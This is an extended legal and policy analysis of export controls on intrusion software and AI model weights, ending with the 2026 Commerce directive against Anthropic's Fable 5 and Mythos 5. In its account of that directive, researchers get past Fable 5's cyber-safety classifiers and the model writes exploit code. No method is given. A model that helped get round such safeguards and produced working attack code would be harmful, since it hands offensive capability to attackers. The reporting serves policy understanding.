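Threatpost called Willcox's case one of the few publicly reported casualties of the control. It also mentions VUPEN, a French company that sold exploits and announced in late 2014 that it was moving to Singapore, which is not part of the arrangement. The timing suggests a link with the new control but does not prove one. Neither case shows how many researchers withheld reports without saying so.

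The largest numbers were forecasts. Martin and Willis predicted that Google would need thousands of licences, perhaps tens of thousands, because its engineers in different countries discuss flaws in emails, chats and bug-tracking systems. They were lobbying against the proposal at the time, and nobody can check their estimate because the proposal never took effect. It may be too high, since BIS expected to issue broad licences. But their account of how the rule would affect ordinary conversations between engineers was sound, and followed from BIS's own description of the controlled technology.

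### The repairs of 2017 and 2021

BIS abandoned the proposal, and the United States went back to the other Wassenaar members. According to Ruohonen and Kimppa, it sought to remove the concept of intrusion software altogether. The other members kept it, and the definition stayed as it was, but in December 2017 the arrangement published three changes to the controls built on it:

- The controls on hardware and software now cover tools for the "command and control" of intrusion software, a narrower phrase than operating or communicating with it.
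- The control on technology no longer applies to information that people exchange for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response".
- Products that only provide basic software updates are exempt.

Vulnerability disclosure here means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them. Incident response means exchanging necessary information about an attack with the people responsible for dealing with it. Rules on AI models could include a similar exemption for people who report ways around a model's safeguards.

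BIS put the revised controls into American law in October 2021, and they took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original decision. The rule created a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), which lets companies send the controlled items to most countries without applying for a licence. The exception does not cover embargoed countries, and it restricts exports to governments and many private buyers in countries that raise security concerns, such as China.

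An exporter also cannot use ACE if it knows or has reason to know that someone will use the item against a computer system "without authorization by the owner, operator, or administrator". This condition depends on the owner's consent, which was not part of the 2013 definition.

The table compares how the two American texts apply to a researcher or company in the United States. The testing tool in it has no encryption, because older rules cover tools that use encryption.

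| Activity | 2015 proposal | Rule in force since March 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Privately explaining to a foreign software maker how an exploit works, so that it can fix the flaw | Licence probably needed | No licence |
| Selling a testing tool to a private company in Germany | Licence needed | No licence in most cases |
| Selling it to a private company in China | Licence needed | Licence needed, with exceptions for banks, hospitals and work on fixing flaws, among others |
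| Selling it to a Chinese government agency | Licence needed | Licence needed |

The October 2021 rule drew 12 comments, down from almost 300 in 2015. The comment period was shorter, but the drop suggests that the changes had removed most of the defenders' objections.

BIS expected only 170 licence applications a year and put the total cost of the paperwork at $2,520. One commenter called this a gross underestimate. BIS replied in the Federal Register (2022) that nobody had supplied better figures. The estimate covers about half an hour per form but not the time lawyers spend working out whether an export needs a licence.

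### What stayed unclear

BIS answered EFF's 2015 question in its *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022). It said that a researcher may privately send a foreign maker an exploit that neither of them will publish, along with an explanation, so that the maker can fix the flaw.

Researchers also share techniques with colleagues who are not responsible for fixing anything, and the exemption does not cover those exchanges. When commenters asked BIS to widen the exemption, BIS answered that much of this information was never controlled, and offered more guidance instead of changing the text. Whether the exemption covers a training course depends partly on who attends, why, and what they will do with the material. In one of BIS's examples, an American expert trains a business partner's security staff in a country such as China, and may need a licence if local officials or their consultants attend.

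Companies also had trouble telling who counted as a government buyer. BIS added examples in May 2022 but kept the requirement covering people acting on a government's behalf. An exporter may therefore have to check whether a freelance researcher abroad works for the state before discussing a flaw with them. One commenter warned that this would discourage cross-border cooperation. BIS thought removing the requirement would let hostile governments obtain the tools through intermediaries.

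BIS was unusually clear that running penetration-testing software from a server in the United States for an overseas client is not an export. Hosted access to an AI model is similar, except that in BIS's example an American tester operates the software, whereas a chatbot's foreign customers use it themselves.

### What supporters of the control gained and lost

The 1990s disputes had united human rights groups and the software industry, since both wanted strong encryption to spread, but spyware divided the campaigners. In its comment on the US proposal, Privacy International, a British campaign group, defended the decision to control surveillance tools but acknowledged widespread concern that the wording could harm security research. EFF opposed the draft, although it thought a rule narrowly tailored to human rights was possible. Some people in the security field also accepted the aim, including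 Grooten (2017), who thought in *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement* that it made sense for the arrangement to cover digital weapons.

Supporters gained a lasting control in Europe, where the EU adopted the definition word for word. In 2016 Italy revoked the general licence under which Hacking Team, a Milan spyware company, had been exporting its products. Supporters also won the control on national-scale internet monitoring, which drew far fewer objections in the United States. It covers only systems that perform every function on a list, including searching traffic for identifiers such as names or email addresses and mapping people's relationships, and few ordinary security products do all of this.

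The United States had no specific control on intrusion tools for eight years, although its encryption rules already covered many of them. The final rule dropped the 2015 proposal's special licensing policy, which named human rights as a consideration, but by then BIS weighed human rights in most licence decisions.

Two weeks after publishing the 2021 rule, BIS restricted exports to the Israeli spyware companies NSO Group and Candiru by name. Naming the companies avoided the problem of defining their products, but it restricted only what they could obtain from American suppliers and left them free to sell spyware to governments.

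## The 2025 US control on model weights: written, never enforced, withdrawn in 2026

In the last week of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It took effect immediately, without a prior draft. In 2015, by contrast, BIS had published a draft rule on intrusion software, received almost 300 comments and dropped the text before anyone had to comply. Most of the AI Diffusion Rule restricted exports of advanced AI chips, but it also put model weights on the Commerce Control List, under control number 4E091. BIS had never controlled weights before, according to the law firm Sidley's *New U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items and Artificial Intelligence Model* (2025).

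Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, and during that time developers had to decide how seriously to take it.

### Why BIS chose the weights

BIS reasoned that a model's architecture and code are often public or fairly easy to reconstruct, while its weights take months of training on thousands of advanced chips. The United States already restricted sales of those chips to China. A rival that could not buy the chips could still get the finished model by obtaining a copy of the weights, and whoever held that copy could send it anywhere.

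The control could not prevent theft directly, because thieves do not apply for export licences. Its defenders argue more convincingly that every copy stored abroad gives thieves another target. The rule limited who could hold copies outside the United States and set security standards for the buildings where they were kept. Foreigners could still use the same models over the internet, so they would lose little, and American companies could go on selling to them.

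Critics answered that the most determined rivals did not need to steal weights because they could use public ones. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the control largely symbolic because it exempted any model whose weights were public, including the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen. BIS had already considered open models. In January 2025 it knew of none trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged the best of them weaker than the best closed models. It also thought that open weights did more good than harm "for now", partly because small groups used them to study safety and defend against cyberattacks. The criticism therefore grows stronger as open models catch up with closed ones, and BIS designed the control to cover fewer models as that happened.

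### What 4E091 covered

The entry covered the "parameters" of any model trained with 10^26 or more operations, and defined parameters as any values a model learns in training. BIS chose this threshold because models below it were already stored around the world and available from foreign companies. BIS treated the number of operations as a reasonable proxy for a model's abilities, a disputed assumption.

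Developers had to count the operations used in initial training and any later fine-tuning, but not in collecting and selecting the data. BIS illustrated the count with a single layer of a network in which every input connects to every output. If the layer has N weights, running one piece of data through it takes 2N operations, and working back through it to correct the weights takes another 4N. Training on D pieces of data therefore takes 6ND operations. Applied to a whole language model with 100 billion weights and 100 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) of training data, the formula gives roughly 6 × 10^25 operations, or 60% of the threshold.

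Many developers also train models on text written by other models. If unpublished text from one of those models accounted for more than 10% of the training operations, the developer had to add the operations spent writing that text to the new model's total. If the model that wrote the text was closed, the developer also had to add the operations spent training it. Otherwise a company could have trained a large model, used its output to train a smaller one, and exported the smaller one freely.

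The entry exempted published weights whatever the size of the model. It also exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than it would take to train a model as capable as the best published one, because BIS saw no reason to guard a closed model when anyone could download a better one. A closed model built from published weights was exempt if its developer's own training added no more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations, or 25% of the operations needed to train a model as capable as the best published one, whichever was higher.

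### Where controlled weights could go

Sending controlled weights to any country required a licence unless an exception applied, and the only exception for weights was Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA). It covered companies headquartered in the United States or 18 other places, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan but not Poland, Israel or India. If these companies stored the weights securely, they could hold them anywhere except Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, such as China.

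The storage standards, which AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces, required companies to keep the weights on machines that no other organisation used. The server area could have no windows, and the data centre needed either guards on patrol around the clock or an alarm system that brought a response within 15 minutes. The operator also had to limit how fast data could leave through each interface, to prevent anyone from slowly extracting the weights. Companies had until January 2026 to meet these standards.

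For a company based anywhere else, officials would presume that they should refuse the licence.

The control also applied to weights made entirely abroad. If a developer trained a model in a foreign data centre that used advanced chips covered by US export rules, the model's weights became subject to the EAR. A French company that trained a large closed model on Nvidia chips in Sweden would have needed a US licence to give the weights to a company in India.

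BIS let companies from the United States and the listed countries have permanent employees of any nationality work with controlled weights without treating this as a deemed export. This removed a problem that AI laboratories face elsewhere in the export rules. The exemption did not mention outsiders, so a laboratory that wanted a visiting foreign researcher to examine a model's weights for safety problems would have had to find another exception or apply for a licence. The researcher could still have tested the model through hosted access, on which the rule put no new restrictions.

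### A company that fine-tunes an open model

Suppose a company in Texas downloads an open-weight model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, trains it further on its own data with another 2.2 × 10^25, and keeps the result closed. The total is 1.12 × 10^26 operations, which is over the threshold.

The company next checks whether its added training is small enough for the exemption. The control entry allows 2.5 × 10^25 operations, so the model is exempt. But BIS's explanation at the front of the same document gives the limit as 2 × 10^25, which would make the model controlled. A court would normally follow the entry, because only the entry is the regulation. A company that had read only the explanation might have applied for a licence it did not need, or decided not to export the weights.

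The 25% alternative does not help this company. If matching the best published model takes 8 × 10^25 operations, 25% of that is 2 × 10^25, which is less than the fixed allowance. The percentage exceeds the fixed allowance only when the best published model needs more than 10^26 operations.

The source of the training data could also change the answer. Suppose that another closed model generated all the data the company used, and that training that model and generating the data took 4 × 10^25 operations. The company's own training is about 20% of the total, above the 10% limit, so it has to add the 4 × 10^25 operations, which raises the total to 1.52 × 10^26. The entry is unclear on whether the added operations also count toward the fine-tuning allowance. If they do, the company has used 6.2 × 10^25 operations and its model is controlled; otherwise, the model is still exempt.

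If the model is controlled, the company's obligations depend on what it does with the weights:

| What the company does | Licence under the January 2025 rule |
|---|---|
| Answers Brazilian customers' prompts from servers in Texas | Not needed |
| Stores the weights on its own servers in Brazil | Not needed if the data centre meets the security standards |
| Gives the weights to a German bank in Frankfurt | Not needed if the bank's data centre meets the security standards |
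| Gives the weights to a Brazilian bank | Needed, and officials would presume refusal |
| Publishes the weights | Not needed |

The company needed a licence to give a copy to one Brazilian bank, but not to publish the weights, which would make them available to every bank in the world. A developer that valued keeping its weights secret would not publish them just to avoid a licence, but the rule gave an undecided developer a slight incentive to publish.

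### What developers and cloud companies could not work out

The formula for counting operations fits the early stages of training best. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and training rewards its good answers. Producing these attempts takes a lot of computing. Producing them is a step in training, which BIS counted, but it also generates data, and BIS did not count data collection. A developer could therefore defend including these operations or leaving them out. Counting was also hard for companies that bought training text, since they might not know which model had written it or how many operations had gone into that model.

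The link to the strongest open model was harder to apply. It had no effect at first, because every known open-weight model was below 10^26 operations, but it would have mattered once someone, in any country, published a model that needed more. The entry and BIS's explanation describe the test differently. Under the explanation, a closed model was exempt if it was less powerful than the best open one, whereas the entry compares operations. Suppose that matching the best open model takes 1.5 × 10^26 operations and a company uses 3 × 10^26 to train a closed model that turns out worse. The company's model is exempt under the explanation but controlled under the entry.

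The figure also had to be worked out, because it was the number of operations needed with "the most efficient" published methods, judged by "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks" that BIS did not name, rather than the number the open model's developer had actually used. Companies could rely on guidance from BIS or on technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, "should such opinions have been published". Otherwise they could ask BIS to classify the model.

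The test firmly ruled out a lower figure when training methods improved, so a new open release could free a closed model from the control but not bring one under it. A developer that lost track of the figure risked applying for a licence it no longer needed, a milder mistake than exporting illegally.

It was also unclear when weights counted as published. The entry borrowed the EAR's general definition, which depends on the public being free to pass the material on. Meta's licence for its Llama models requires very large companies to ask permission to use them but does not stop people passing the weights on, so Llama probably qualified, though neither the entry nor its notes mention licence terms. Nor was it clear whether stolen weights posted online counted, because the entry says only "published", whereas the part of the rule on data centres exempts "intentional publication". If they did,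 one theft could have raised the exemption threshold for every closed developer.

Cloud companies had to assess models they had not built. BIS added a warning sign, red flag 28, to its guidance for exporters. It covered renting out computing power to train a 4E091 model for a customer whose parent company was outside the listed countries. BIS considered this "a substantial risk" because the customer might send the weights abroad, and the cloud company might then have "aided and abetted" the violation. The cloud company was supposed to ask whether the customer meant to export the model. If so, it had to apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one.

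A cloud company can see how many chips a customer rents and for how long, so it can estimate the largest training run the customer could have completed on them. It usually cannot see whether the customer did part of the training with another provider, started from open weights, or used text from a closed model. Any of these could determine whether 4E091 applied. Red flag 28 did not specify how far the company had to investigate or what to do if it doubted the customer's answer.

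### Eighteen months on the books

On May 13, 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it had told its enforcement staff not to enforce the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". It "announced" a rescission on the web page but "initiated" one in the linked document, dated a day earlier. It also promised a formal notice and a replacement rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

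Neither followed that year, and 4E091 stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO, Congress's audit agency, whether the announcement was itself a rule that Commerce should have sent to Congress. Commerce sent a draft replacement for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March.

GAO answered Warren on May 12, 2026, in decision B-337935. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must send a new rule to both houses of Congress and to GAO's head before it can take effect, and Congress then has 60 days to use a fast procedure to reject it. Commerce argued that the announcement was only the first step towards a formal rescission, and that it only told the public how officials would use their discretion. GAO agreed that the rescission was unfinished and that there was nothing to review there. It disagreed about non-enforcement, because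 officials had made a final decision that the rule's obligations would not apply to any company, with no further steps planned. GAO also quoted Commerce's statement that the decision would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties". It concluded that the announcement was a rule and that Commerce should have submitted it to Congress.

GAO advises Congress and could not make Commerce enforce the control, so its decision did not make companies more likely to face a penalty. But the decision made it hard to argue that the control had lapsed. In principle, a later administration could have pursued companies for unlicensed exports made while the rule was still law. Those companies would have had a good fair-notice defence, because the government had told them it would not enforce the rule.

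Commentators in mid-2026 gave different answers on whether the rule still existed. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, labelled it "defunct" in May. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reported that the government had not formally rescinded it but was choosing not to enforce it. Both descriptions were fair, AGORA's of the rule's practical effect and the law firm's of its legal status.

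Chip exporters faced the same confusion. The AI Diffusion Rule had rewritten older chip restrictions, and exporters could not be sure whether those still applied. BIS took more than a year to clarify, on May 31, 2026, that Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad still needed licences under a 2023 requirement, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains.

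On November 19, 2026, BIS formally rescinded the regulations that implemented the AI Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) reports that BIS removed most of the rule but kept a licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of its controls on foreign-made chips. The removed provisions included 4E091, the control number for model weights, which had remained in law until that day. The provision on foreign-made weights applied only to items under 4E091, so it no longer covers anything. Unpublished weights can still be subject to the EAR, as they could be before 2025, but they no longer have their own control number.

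Under the same November rule, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know that it will provide a "significant" amount of computing to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. BIS set the threshold at the equivalent of roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. A supplier can tell whether a data centre meets that threshold more easily than it could tell whether a customer's model fell under 4E091. But the threshold applies across "linked data centers", and Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to check whether theirs count as linked.

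### What lawyers advised and what developers did

In January 2025 law firms treated the control as lasting. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025) predicted that the concerns behind the rule would continue to motivate Trump officials. It advised companies to assess their plans for training and deploying models at once, and to set up procedures for obtaining licences. Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* (2025) also told companies to study the new limits on weights. A client that followed Gibson Dunn's advice would have spent up to three and a half months preparing for a rule that the government then abandoned.

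Some early summaries repeated BIS's own contradictions. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) said officials would presume refusal for every application to export weights. BIS had written this in its explanation of the regulation, but on the next page it wrote that officials would presume approval for the listed countries. The regulation itself presumes refusal only for companies based outside those countries. A developer with a customer in Japan could have read the summary and decided that an application was hopeless.

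After May 2025, legal advice became more cautious and less specific, as in Pillsbury's call for "risk-based decisions". A company that thought the control would never be enforced had little reason to follow it.

The effect on releases is harder to trace. GAO described in detail how non-enforcement changed companies' obligations, but it named no developer that had delayed, altered or cancelled a release because of 4E091. Commerce's general claim that the rule was harmful to industry also covered the rule's much larger section on chips.

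The rule probably changed few releases. Developers did not need a licence under it to offer a closed model worldwide as a hosted service or to publish an open one. The control applied only when a company moved closed weights abroad, which the developers of the most advanced models seldom offered to do for customers. No company ever had to comply, because the government gave up enforcement before the deadline. The exemption for open weights may not be the reason open-weight models appeared while the rule was in the regulations, since Meta, DeepSeek and others were publishing weights before January 2025.

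The control could have influenced less visible decisions, such as which foreign data centres held copies of a model or whether a company would install its model on a foreign customer's machines. Companies rarely announce such decisions, and they had their own commercial and security reasons to limit copies. When the Commerce Department wanted to restrict particular models in June 2026, it sent their developer a letter, although 4E091 was still in the regulations.

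## The June 2026 directive against two Anthropic models

On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. This went further than control number 4E091, which let foreigners use a closed American model over the internet as long as its weights stayed where they were. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that evening. Lutnick withdrew the requirement 18 days later, and no court decided whether he had the power to impose it.

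### What Anthropic had already withheld by choice

Anthropic restricted access to its strongest model before any official told it to. In April 2026 it shared Mythos Preview with a limited group of companies and institutions, warning that the model was too good at finding security flaws to distribute more widely (Fortune, 2026). These organisations took part in Project Glasswing, a programme for using the model to defend software.

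Anthropic followed the same pattern when it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that both share one underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 was for the general public, so Anthropic added classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that appear to seek help with a cyberattack. It deliberately set them to block some requests that were probably harmless, and it made this safety margin much larger than in any earlier launch. It also began keeping customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to get past the safeguards.

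Anthropic made all of these choices before the letter arrived, so the letter cannot have caused them. The company had been working with officials since the spring on the executive order of June 2, and it probably expected their interest in Fable 5. But no law required the safeguards or the limits on Mythos Preview, and Anthropic had its own reasons not to sell a hacking tool to the public.

### From release to withdrawal

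Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report within three days of the launch.

The two sides disagree about what followed. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, and the company refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes him as saying that the bypass allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the company had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had heard nothing earlier about a national security threat. But the same article describes several calls in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued to senior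 officials that the bypass was narrow, so he knew what worried them before the letter came, even if there was little time to respond.

Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. Bloomberg's account, carried in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), describes threats of criminal and civil penalties but no explanation of why the restrictions were necessary. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026) lists the transactions that needed a licence: sending either model out of the United States, moving it between or within foreign countries, and releasing it to a foreign person on American soil, including Anthropic's own staff. The requirement would last until the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent another letter.

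More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts urged Lutnick to lift the restrictions. On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent him a dozen questions, which Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026). They asked what Anthropic would have to do to make the models available again and who in the administration would decide.

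On June 26 Lutnick eased the requirement for Mythos 5 only. A second letter exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic said the approved organisations operated and defended critical infrastructure. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick credited Anthropic in the letter with addressing the risks that had led to the shutdown. On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models, and on July 1 Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide.

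### Whether a model is "technology"

Lutnick relied on two provisions. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach certain foreign military-intelligence users. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. To use either provision against a chatbot, the department needs to show that the model is something the export rules cover and that letting a foreigner use it is an export.

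A company can copy a weights file and send it abroad, and Rozenshtein calls weights the cleanest fit for export controls. But the legal definition of technology covers information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick named no such item. The definition's mention of "models" does not help the case for controlling weights, since the firm dates it to 1996 or earlier.

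Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves, and Mayer Brown thinks this may be the first time the department has treated an AI model, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The distinction matters for hosted access. If only the weights file is controlled, the letter affects Anthropic's foreign engineers who work with that file but hardly any customers. If the whole working system is controlled, the department can argue that a person who uses the system has received it.

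Commerce could instead have called the models software, but that would have weakened its control inside the United States. The deemed export rule covers only technology and source code, and a model in the form a machine runs looks more like object code. A foreigner in California could then receive a copy without a deemed export.

Another possibility is to treat a model's answers as technology. Rozenshtein notes that an answer might contain information necessary to develop or use equipment for cyberattacks, and the user clearly receives the answer. Just Security makes a similar point about missile and radar designs. The controls on intrusion software, in force since 2022, already restrict some technology of this kind.

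This theory is the most plausible reading of the rules, but it covers far less than Lutnick's letter did. Most people abroad who use Fable 5 never ask for anything dangerous. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that the letter targeted the models by name and mentioned neither their answers nor the controlled items those answers might help someone build. The intrusion-software rules also let companies send most covered information to most countries without a licence, so they do not lead to a worldwide ban.

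### BIS's earlier answers about cloud services

BIS had told companies for years that letting a foreigner use a computer in the United States was not an export. In an advisory opinion, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) concluded that renting out computing capacity over the internet was outside the EAR because the provider sent the customer no goods, software or technology. Sending the customer controlled software or technical manuals would still be an export. It also said that providers did not have to ask about customers' nationality and were not the exporters of data that customers produced on the providers' machines.

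The cloud customers chose which programs to run, and the provider could not see them. With a chatbot, the AI company supplies the model that composes the answer, so it is harder to argue that the customer alone produced the result. BIS had warned that different facts might lead to different obligations.

In a 2011 opinion, BIS considered a cloud company whose foreign network staff might see controlled technology that customers had stored. In a passage quoted by Export Law Blog, BIS reasoned that the company was not an exporter, so letting the staff monitor the system was not a deemed export. This reasoning does not cover Anthropic's foreign engineers, because the technology they see belongs to Anthropic.

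The closest precedent concerns an online store whose foreign customers use a program on an American server without downloading it. In its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), the Bureau of Industry and Security found no export of software, so the customers could use certain restricted encryption programs without a licence even if they worked for foreign governments. But the agency added that "there may be export of technology in this context", without explaining when. A government lawyer defending the June letter would probably start with that clause, since it leaves room to treat some of a model's answers as exports.

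*Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), aimed in part to clarify how the rules apply to cloud computing. According to Harvard Law Review, BIS explained that potential access to technology does not legally count as a release, because nothing has yet been revealed. Fable 5 customers see only the model's answers, not its weights.

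The table applies these statements to Anthropic's models. It assumes that the weights count as technology and that nobody has published them.

| What the foreigner does | What the foreigner receives | Export, on BIS's published view before June 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Works on the weights at Anthropic's office in California | The weights | Probably a deemed export |
| Obtains a copy of the weights in Germany | The weights | Yes |
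| Asks the hosted model for a recipe from Canada | An ordinary answer | No |
| Asks the hosted model from Canada how to build an attack tool, and gets past the safeguards | Possibly controlled technology | Unsettled |

The House had also acted as if BIS lacked power over remote use. In January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to items covered by the EAR, and the bill was still pending at the end of June. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both take the bill as a sign that existing law does not give BIS this power. One chamber's vote is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power that an agency arguably has. BIS's own conduct is stronger evidence, because it left the 2009, 2011 and 2014 opinions on its website and put no new limits on hosted access in its 2025 control on weights.

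The three opinions would also have given Anthropic a fair-notice defence for serving foreigners before June 12. After that date the company had notice of the new reading, so the remaining question was whether that reading was lawful.

### From military-intelligence users to every foreigner

Section 744.22 concerns military-intelligence users connected with named countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. BIS had often sent is-informed letters, mostly about chips and chipmaking equipment for China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that those letters named particular customers and relied on a similar power concerning weapons of mass destruction. Lutnick's letter covered every foreign national, and Mayer Brown calls that use of the military-intelligence provision unprecedented.

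The department's best answer is that the provision also covers diversion, the risk that someone will pass an item on to a forbidden user. Hosted access is easy to divert. An intelligence officer could open an account through a front company in Singapore, and Anthropic admitted that it could not reliably check its users' nationality. On this argument, if officials cannot tell which foreign users are fronts, they have to restrict all foreign users.

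This argument would turn a provision about a few countries into a power over all trade, because almost any product that people can resell could eventually reach a forbidden user. It also fits some of the people the letter covers badly. Anthropic knows who its own Canadian engineers are, and their nationality does not make them a likely route to Russian military intelligence.

The talks before the letter do not support the argument either. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos with the company, which already bars customers in China. If that is right, the two sides were arguing about the safeguards, and the military-intelligence risk appeared only in the letter. Lutnick still relied on the diversion rationale when he explained the June 30 withdrawal, citing BIS's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models (Fox Business,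 *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

### The power over emerging technology

The 2018 statute's section on emerging technology is not limited to military-intelligence users in particular countries, so it might justify a worldwide requirement. The word "interim" suggests that the Commerce Department may act before finishing a full rule. HEAL Security reports that the department had never before used the provision against a commercially available AI model.

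The House members asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the emerging-technology section requires before it identifies a technology for control. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that the law required none. According to S&P Global (2026), he said that is-informed letters do not necessarily go through the process that BIS uses for licences. Even if that is true, the emerging-technology section may require its own process.

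Even a valid interim control would restrict only exports of the technology. It could extend the licence requirement from a few countries to all of them, but it would not make an answer to a foreigner's prompt an export. Under either provision, such an answer counts as an export only if the department's new reading of "release" holds.

Other legal powers would not have worked much better. Harvard Law Review discusses the President's emergency economic powers, which the Treasury already uses to restrict some cloud services to Russia. The statute that grants those powers bars controls on "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could act in a more orderly way within the export rules by publishing the technical features that concern it under control number 0Y521, a temporary category for items it has not yet classified elsewhere. Developers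 could then check their models against those features, but BIS would still have to explain why hosted access is an export.

### Cyberattacks, distillation and the case for acting fast

The danger was real enough to justify concern. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Because Fable 5 is built on the same model, a bypass that removed all its safeguards would give those abilities to anyone with an account. Attackers could act within hours, while an ordinary rule takes months to write. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, though it wants Congress to define a fair and transparent process.

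The best reason to treat access as a release is distillation, in which a company sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The new model acquires some of the original's abilities. Anthropic has warned that foreign laboratories, including China's DeepSeek, have done this to its models. BIS did not have distillation in mind when it wrote that potential access reveals nothing.

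Harvard Law Review replies with an analogy to object code. Programmers can reconstruct source code from object code with great effort, yet the rule on deemed exports excludes object code, so the possibility of laborious extraction does not seem to count as a release. The analogy works for foreigners inside the United States but less well for those abroad, because sending a program overseas is an export of software even if the copy contains only object code. A more practical objection is that distillation takes a great many questions, so limits on volume and checks on suspicious accounts would address it, while a licence for one person's single question would add almost nothing.

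The seriousness of the bypass is also in dispute. Anthropic tested older and weaker models, including rivals', and reports that several found the same flaws as Fable 5 and that all of them could write the same demonstration code. If so, the bypass gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion, but others could repeat the test. The government has not published its evidence. Kessler said the letter was based on an evaluation of the risks, and that such assessments are the responsibility of the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

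On the public record, export law supports controls on copies of the weights and perhaps on certain dangerous answers, but it gives little support for requiring a licence for every foreign user.

### A lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Anthropic did not challenge the letter in court, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company, sued the government in Washington on June 23 (The Next Web, 2026). Legion had built its platform with Fable 5, and some of its developers worked remotely from Canada. It claims a contractual right to use the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* quotes the complaint as saying that Anthropic "took no independent action to restrict Legion's access".

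Legion asked the court to cancel the letter and planned to seek an order stopping its enforcement. It argued that the department had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, that no control classification covered cloud-hosted models, and that the models were protected informational materials. The first argument mattered because courts cannot review most BIS decisions simply for being unreasonable.

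Legion was in a better position to sue than Anthropic because it did not depend on BIS for permission to sell its products and had already suffered a definite loss. But it dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a post by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it. No judge ruled on whether hosted access is an export. BIS could therefore use the same theory again, and the next developer would have to choose whether to follow BIS's published opinions or its most recent letter.

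### What Anthropic changed

Lutnick's letter covered foreign nationals, but Anthropic cut off Americans too, saying that the order took effect immediately and that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An internet address shows roughly where a user is but not their citizenship, and the letter covered a French tourist in Ohio as well as a customer in Paris. Mythos 5 had so few customers that Anthropic might have been able to ask each one for a list of its American staff. That was not possible for Fable 5, which Anthropic described as deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

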